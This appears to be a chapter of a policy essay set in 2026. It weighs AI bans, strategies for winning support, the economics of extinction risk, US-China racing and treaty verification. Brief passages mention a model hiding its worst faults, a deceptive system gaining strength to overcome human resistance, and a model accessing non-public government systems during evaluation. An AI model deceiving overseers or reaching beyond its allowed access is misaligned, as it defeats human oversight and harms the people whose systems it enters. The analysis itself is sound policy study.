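Specialized tools can also be dangerous. The models that generated working virus genomes in 2025 specialized in DNA, and a system that was good only at AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. Aguirre's limits would do most to reduce loss of control and gradual disempowerment, but governments would still need DNA screening and tests for automated research. By late 2026, enforcing the limits would also mean taking products away from people, because the coding agents that companies now sell are already fairly general, quite autonomous and in some fields better than most experts.

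### Accidents as a way to win support

All of these measures need a majority that does not yet exist. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity might survive AI. One is a "cultural plateau", in which the world bans dangerous AI research. They suggest that campaigners could use an accident or near miss to unite people behind a ban. They also say that safety work might increase existential risk by preventing small accidents that would have alarmed the public.

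Some invented numbers show when that would be true. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance of a survivable accident bad enough to bring about a ban, and a 2% chance of an irreversible catastrophe. The chance that the survivable accident comes first is about

$$\frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.02} \approx 83\%$$

If safety work halves the chance of the smaller accident and does nothing about the catastrophe, the figure falls to 71%. If it halves both, the figure stays at 83% and people also gain time. Safety work therefore backfires only if it is much better at preventing small accidents than large ones. That could happen, since companies can fix the faults they see while a capable model hides the worst ones, but the possibility is a weak reason to stop fixing faults.

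In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred consider it ethically doubtful and unreliable to let people come to serious harm in the hope of prompting a ban. The harm is hard to justify when the ban may never follow. If an accident killed a few people, the industry could describe it as a glitch that engineers had already fixed. A much larger accident might come too late for a ban to help, and a deceptive system might give no warning until it was strong enough to overcome human resistance.

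The moral objection is much weaker if campaigners try to prevent accidents and have a proposal ready in case one happens anyway. Germany is an encouraging example. In 2010 its government extended the lives of the country's nuclear reactors. In March 2011 a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, and less than four months later the German parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close all of Germany's reactors. Germany had a large antinuclear movement with decades of experience, so the accident added pressure for a policy many voters already wanted. Japan itself later restarted some of its reactors.

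The AI incidents of July 2026 caused no deaths, and no country responded with a ban. Sanders announced his bill about six weeks later, arguing that it was irresponsible to let companies advance a technology when its makers acknowledged they were losing control of it. Casar's call for a narrower ban followed a published measurement. Politicians can evidently respond to evidence before a disaster happens, though so far they have responded only with bills.

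### Mass unemployment as a way to win support

Sterri and Skjelbred, of the University of Oslo, would rather rely on job losses than on an accident to build support for a ban. If AI replaced workers quickly in many countries, they argue, unions could organize across borders and demand a global ban on frontier research. Small businesses facing ruin might join them. Unemployment is harder than an accident to dismiss as a glitch, and labour movements can mobilize many more people than AI safety groups. The job losses would have to be fast. If they were gradual, governments could calm workers with small concessions, and many workers would blame themselves for failing to retrain.

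The paper concludes that, in the short run, this strategy might mean supporting faster automation and opposing measures that soften its effects, including a universal basic income. On this view, welfare policy would increase existential risk by calming the workers who might otherwise stop AI.

Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge that unemployed experts might be more willing to help terrorists, that angry voters might choose an authoritarian government, and that instability could make nuclear war more likely. They think allowing automation is less wrong than allowing accidents, because society normally lets firms replace workers with machines and because automation has made people much richer in the long run. But allowing a firm to automate for profit is different from encouraging job losses in the hope of a revolt. They admit that the plan might require some safety advocates to hasten automation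 while others organize its victims, and that it could collapse if the public found out. Workers would be right to feel used, and a ban that depended on deceiving voters would be a poor example of democratic policy.

They also respond to the objection that AI could become dangerous before it replaces enough people. They argue that automation is likely to come first because developers need investors, investors want revenue, and revenue requires products that people use. This argument has become less convincing now that AI companies use their best models for research before customers get them.

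Workers might not ask for the right kind of ban, either. The contracts that Hollywood writers and dockworkers won did not limit AI research. Sterri and Skjelbred warn that a ban on deployment would let investors keep paying for more powerful systems while they waited for the ban to end. Their strategy depends on unions demanding more than their members' immediate interests require. A coalition formed openly, with unions supporting research limits in return for income support, would be slower to build but much less risky than hoping for a crisis.

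### The economic case for and against stopping

Stopping AGI would mean giving up its benefits. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, weighs those benefits against the danger. It considers scenarios from human extinction to extraordinary abundance, and what a "representative individual", an imaginary average person, would choose. This person would spend heavily to lower even a small risk of extinction, and in some cases would prefer that nobody develop AI capable of doing all human work.

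Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) has a simpler model that shows how this can happen. AI raises the growth of consumption to 10% a year but brings a 1% yearly chance of extinction. People can use it for as long as they like and then stop for good, which ends both the growth and the danger. They should continue as long as

$$\frac{\text{value of a year of life}}{\text{a year's consumption}} < \frac{10\%}{1\%} = 10$$

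The ratio on the left starts at about 6 and goes up as people get richer, because they have more to live for and each extra dollar matters less. How quickly it goes up depends on a number called γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value:

| γ | Years before stopping | Consumption multiplied by | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4.4% |
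| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2.4% |

When γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption is always worth the same to them, so people accept a one in three chance of extinction for enormous wealth. At values nearer 2, which economists often use, people stop within five years. If the yearly risk is above about 1.7%, the right-hand side falls below 6 and people prefer never to start, whatever γ is.

The case against stopping is stronger if AI also cures diseases, because people are then weighing lives saved against lives risked. Someone with 40 years left who could expect 80 with AGI would gain expected years of life by accepting any chance of immediate extinction below 50%. That calculation leaves out everyone not yet born. Calculations for an average person are also a poor guide to voters' interests if most of the new wealth goes to a few owners, because everyone else would face the same risk for a much smaller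 reward. A public fund that shared the wealth would therefore strengthen the economic case for continuing.

A pause is easier to defend than a permanent ban, because it only postpones the benefits. About 60 million people die each year out of eight billion. Assume, very generously, that AGI would end all death as soon as it arrived. A one-year delay would then cost as many lives as an extinction risk of

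$$\frac{60\ \text{million}}{8\ \text{billion}} = 0.75\%$$

If only people alive today count, a one-year delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could easily believe that a well-used year would do that, but if the estimate is 0.5%, even eliminating the risk would not be enough.

### Emergency powers without an end

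Liberals fear that the prospect of extinction could justify almost any use of power. Individual rights seem to count for little against the survival of the species, and the emergency has no obvious end, since people can't forget how to build AI. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticize the most influential approach to existential risk for relying on a moral outlook that most people don't share and for recommending dangerous remedies. They think this approach is especially open to "securitisation", where leaders present an issue as a threat to survival and take it out of ordinary politics. Bostrom's surveillance remedy shows how far such reasoning can go. Cremer and Kemp want the public to have much more say in which risks to take and how to prevent them.

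The natural reply is that a ban passed by an elected legislature and reviewable by courts is ordinary lawmaking. Since 1990, British law has made it a crime to keep a human embryo growing in a laboratory for more than 14 days, punishable by up to ten years in prison. Parliament debated the limit in public and can change it, and enforcing it has not required suspending civil liberties. Sanders and Casar are also proposing a criminal statute with a regulator.

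A ban need not be an emergency power if parliament passes it and courts can review it, but parliaments and courts can also approve bad laws. After the terrorist attacks in Paris in November 2015, the French government declared a state of emergency and within weeks put 24 climate activists under house arrest to keep them from protesting at a UN conference. The highest administrative court let the orders it reviewed stand. Parliament extended the emergency six times, and by the time it ended two years later, parliament had written many of its powers into ordinary law.

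How intrusive an AI ban becomes will depend largely on how many people could break it. At present, training a frontier model takes a huge data center, so inspectors would have to watch only a small number of companies. This may not last. At the rates Genewein and colleagues estimate, better chips and algorithms together cut the cost of training a given model about 4.5-fold a year. A model that costs $100 million to train today would cost, five years later,

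$$\frac{\$100\ \text{million}}{4.5^{5}} \approx \$54{,}000$$

A ban would slow this decline by stopping much of the research behind it, but would probably not end it. The government might then have to either let the ban fail or search the computers of small businesses and private citizens. Congress could keep control of that decision by limiting inspections to large data centers and requiring a new vote, perhaps every three years, before inspections could extend further. Before each vote, a citizens' assembly could report on whether the danger still justified the law.

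## Whether one country's rules suffice when rivals keep building

Congress can set the powers of American inspectors, but it can't send them into a data center in Shanghai. If the United States slows down and China doesn't, a Chinese company could build the dangerous system instead, perhaps a little later. Americans would then face much the same risk as before and have less influence over the technology. On this view, a democracy that regulates AI strictly may only move the risk abroad.

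People who take the danger seriously also worry that rivals will keep building. In September 2026 Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown in AI development but warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and endanger national security, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). President Trump told reporters the same month that "whoever wins with AI wins".

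### A race between two states

A small game with invented numbers shows where the objection is right. Two countries each choose to be careful or to rush. If humanity survives, they share a prize of 100, which stands for the wealth and influence from AI. They split it evenly if they make the same choice, but if only one rushes, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Both get nothing if there is a catastrophe, and the chance of that is 5% if both are careful, 20% if one rushes and 40% if both do.

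Each country expects its share multiplied by the chance of survival:

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 0.95 × 50 = 47.5 | 0.80 × 20 = 16 |
| Rush | 0.80 × 80 = 64 | 0.60 × 50 = 30 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each country gets a higher payoff by rushing, whatever its rival does, so both rush. Each then gets 30 instead of the 47.5 it would have had if neither rushed, and the risk of catastrophe is eight times as high.

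In this example, if one country slows down alone, the chance of catastrophe falls from 40% to 20%. But that country's expected payoff falls from 30 to 16, while its rival's rises from 30 to 64. For all of the risk to move abroad, one rushing country would have to be as dangerous as two. That could be true if all the danger came from whichever project finished first, and that project's builders would cut the same corners with or without a competitor.

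### Greater danger, or a shared prize

Countries have more reason to be careful if rushing is more dangerous. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 50% if one country rushes and 75% if both do:

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 47.5 | 10 |
| Rush | 40 | 12.5 |

A country now does best by being careful if its rival is careful too, though it should still rush if its rival does. Its choice therefore depends on how far it trusts its rival to be careful. With these numbers, it should be careful if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that its rival will be.

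Leaders act on their own estimate of the risk, which may be wrong. If Washington believed these higher figures and Beijing believed the original ones, Beijing would rush regardless. Washington would expect that and rush too, since 12.5 is better than 10. Convincing one government of the danger is therefore not enough, and a test result that both trusted might help a great deal.

The countries could also agree in advance to share the prize more evenly. With the original risks and a 58/42 split, the game looks like this:

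| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 47.5 | 33.6 |
| Rush | 46.4 | 30 |

Now each country does better by being careful whatever the other does, so neither has to trust the other to hold back, but both have to trust the winner to pay. A winner that would otherwise have kept 80 must hand over 22, more than a quarter of its winnings, when nobody can force it to.

Richer countries have paid poorer ones to give up a harmful technology before. China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, until richer countries agreed in 1990 to create a fund to help pay for substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. But the fund paid as the work went along, and the technology they gave up didn't offer military superiority. If much of what the winner of an AI race gains is power over other countries, yearly payments will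 not make the loser feel safe. Giving the loser access to the winner's best models might, but it would also help the loser's army and anyone who stole the models from the loser.

### What the result depends on

The temptation to rush comes mostly from the 80/20 split. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will spread through the economy slowly, the first country to build the best model may gain only a modest advantage. A 58/42 split that arose this way would have the same effect as one set by agreement, and rushing would be a mistake even for a selfish country. But if an intelligence explosion made a short lead permanent, the split could be more unequal than 80/20.

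In the game, the two countries also start level and each chooses only once. In late 2026 the United States is ahead, by several months if hacking ability is a guide, so American companies could probably spend some of that time on safety without losing their lead. If the leader slows down, its followers also have less to copy. Real governments can slow down for a while, see what the rival does and respond. This makes cooperation easier, as long as each can observe what the other is doing and neither can win in a single burst.

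Finally, the game treats each country as one decision maker that cares only about its own share, which neither country is. American companies race each other as well as China, and a domestic law can stop the race among them without cooperation from abroad.

### Export controls

The United States tries to influence the AI race without China's agreement by restricting sales of advanced AI chips. In November 2026 the most advanced chip China could buy under license was Nvidia's second-tier H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Commerce Department had just tightened the rules again, partly to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power in data centers abroad.

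Suppose that, in the original game, chip controls hold China back so much that it only draws level if it rushes while the United States is careful. The American payoff from being careful is then 0.80 × 50 = 40 instead of 16. But if both countries rush, the United States might now win 80% of the prize, which gives it a payoff of 0.60 × 80 = 48. Being careful now lowers the payoff by 8 points instead of 14, but rushing is still the better choice for a selfish government. Export controls give a government time it could use for safety, but they don't make it do so.

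Export controls also give China a reason to make its own chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s while trying to make their own, though he thought they were probably many years behind. If China succeeds, the United States will lose its main leverage and a convenient way of counting China's chips.

### The Security Council and the US refusal

On September 23, 2026, France convened a UN Security Council session on AI. Borenstein and Peltz report that Amodei asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing, loss of control and misuse. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios replied that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or create new global governance. Instead, he offered to share the technology's benefits with allies and partners.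 That offer would change nothing in the two-state game, because the rival would not receive the benefits and they would not depend on anyone's restraint.

China did not propose limits on frontier research at the session either, at least in the remarks reported by ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Its ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against countries forming technological blocs and urged them to promote open-source models. Open-source models would spread the benefits of AI widely, but also the risk of misuse. The United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution, so the council can't impose binding rules on either.

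Britain will lead the G20 in 2027. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband said Britain would put control of AI at the center of discussions and seek a single set of global standards for safe development. The G20 includes both the United States and China, which is an advantage over a club of democracies, but it works by consensus and its declarations are not binding. Britain could still secure something useful, such as a common test for AI's biological or hacking abilities that national regulators could then write into law.

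### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

Two days after the Security Council session, Trump and President Xi Jinping ended a summit in Washington by agreeing to a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, the governments had not publicly said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

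An incident channel could prevent a war that nobody intended. In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. Australia is an American ally, but if a model did the same to a Chinese military network, Beijing might take it for an attack. A quick, believable explanation could stop Beijing from retaliating. However, the channel is for use after something has gone wrong and does not limit what either country builds.

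It is doubtful whether the US-China dialogue on AI met separately in November, as planned. China's commerce ministry said a first exchange had already taken place in September during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the Chinese text of the summit agreement put the next exchange "in November" and the American text "by November". Bessent said on November 10 that Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

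Presidents Xi and Trump discussed AI when they met for an hour on November 19. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue by early December, so the leaders' conversation may have replaced it.

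Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. Such an agreement could reduce the risk of an accidental war, but it doesn't slow the race to build more capable models. On the same day, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent expected the presidents to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

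### What inspectors could check

Under an agreement to slow down, each country would need a way to verify that the other is complying. In the version of the game where the problem is trust, verification could be enough to solve it.

Inspectors would have an advantage at first because frontier training is hard to hide. An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second in training, or about 3.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> in 90 days. A training run at the American state laws' threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would therefore need

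$$\frac{10^{26}}{3.1 \times 10^{21}} \approx 32{,}000\ \text{chips}$$

With cooling, the chips would draw about 45 megawatts, enough for more than 30,000 American homes. Satellites can detect a building large enough to hold them, and its power lines and cooling equipment give a rough idea of how many chips it could hold.

Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The company would keep a record of the whole training run, and inspectors would check that snapshots from a sample of chips matched the record. Inspectors would not have to watch the training, but they would need to know where nearly all the chips were.

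| What the agreement limits | How inspectors could check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Makers' sales records, serial numbers, counts on site | Smuggled chips and secret factories |
| Data centers | Satellite images, power use, visits | Small or disguised sites |
| Large training runs | Snapshots and training records | Runs split among many sites, and better algorithms |
| Automated AI research | Auditors inside the company | Research that looks like ordinary use of a model |
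| Military use without human approval | Almost nothing from outside | Nearly all of it |

Smuggling is already a serious gap. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If those chips were as good as H100s, they would be enough for four simultaneous training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations each.

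Better algorithms are a bigger problem in the long run. If algorithms improve threefold each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, about 130 H100s could train an equally capable model five years later, few enough to fit in an ordinary server room. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which MIRI researchers published in 2025, proposes for this reason that countries be required to monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. It also proposes restricting research on better algorithms, but this would be very hard to enforce because researchers can work out an algorithm on a whiteboard.

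An agreement on chips would also do little about existing models. The July incident with Mythos 5, for example, didn't require a new training run. A government could keep every promise about training and still use its current models to automate research or help its police watch dissidents.

### Missiles and germs

The Cold War produced one arms agreement with thorough inspections and another with none. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692. Each side inspected the other's bases, and American inspectors stayed outside a missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, checking what left.

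The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but did not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons program until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

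Inspectors could count missiles under the INF Treaty because missiles were large, came from known factories and had only a military use. Biological weapons are harder to inspect for, because the equipment for growing anthrax also makes vaccines and a dangerous culture fits in a small vial. Frontier AI resembles missiles in that training it currently requires large facilities, but in almost every other way it is closer to biological weapons. Data centers serve hospitals and banks as well as armies, and a thief can carry out a finished model on a few hard drives. An agreement like the INF Treaty could therefore work for the largest data centers, but probably only while training requires them.

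Inspection also doesn't guarantee compliance. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned, spent years pressing it to comply and withdrew in 2019. Both Cold War agreements also covered weapons that the superpowers could do without. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because it had nuclear ones, and both sides kept thousands of other nuclear weapons after signing the INF Treaty in 1987. Governments may be much less willing to give up AGI, which they expect to bring them wealth as well as military power. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that the value both countries place on AI for global competition makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

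### Whether an agreement with a dictatorship is democratic

Lazar and Pascal's test for democracy is that the public must be able to set the agenda and refuse. An agreement between the United States and China could meet that test in only one of the two countries. The Senate approved the INF Treaty with the Soviet Union, a one-party state, by 93 votes to 5 after months of hearings, so Americans had consented through their representatives to limits on their own weapons. Soviet citizens had no say over the treaty or the missiles.

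By that standard, the 2026 arrangements are hardly democratic even on the American side, because two presidents made them without a vote in Congress. The lack of a vote matters little for an incident channel, but a promise to stop training frontier models would affect jobs, savings and medical research. A president could also easily break a private promise, so a treaty or law would be more credible to Beijing as well as more democratic.

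The Chinese foreign ministry wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). That would give a say to nearly 200 countries that would share the risk of extinction but have no seat at a summit between Trump and Xi. But it would not make any resulting agreement democratic for people whose governments don't hold free elections.

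*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already requires states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, even without a new agreement. It bases this duty on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, which says that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying action against irreversible harm. Courts have accepted a similar argument about climate change. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court relied partly on the right to life when it ordered the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions faster. But such a ruling works only if the government obeys its own courts, and neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. If lawsuits slowed AI only in countries with independent judges, rivals elsewhere could keep building, which would strengthen the objection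 that one country's rules are not enough.

An agreement could also strengthen a dictatorship. If it allowed advanced AI only in government-approved laboratories, China's leaders would have an international excuse to take complete control of the technology at home. The agreement might then reduce the risk of a catastrophe caused by losing control of AI, but increase the risk from concentrated power. Negotiators could reduce this danger by limiting what government laboratories may build, as well as what companies may build.

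Cheating on an AI treaty would probably be easier to hide in China than in the United States. Chinese officials who concealed a training run would have much less to fear from journalists, whistleblowers or a change of administration than American officials would. American voters therefore have good reason to insist on inspections, and on the right to withdraw if China blocks them. The INF Treaty required six months' notice to withdraw. That would be too long for AI, because a country that had stopped its own research could lose its entire lead while it waited.
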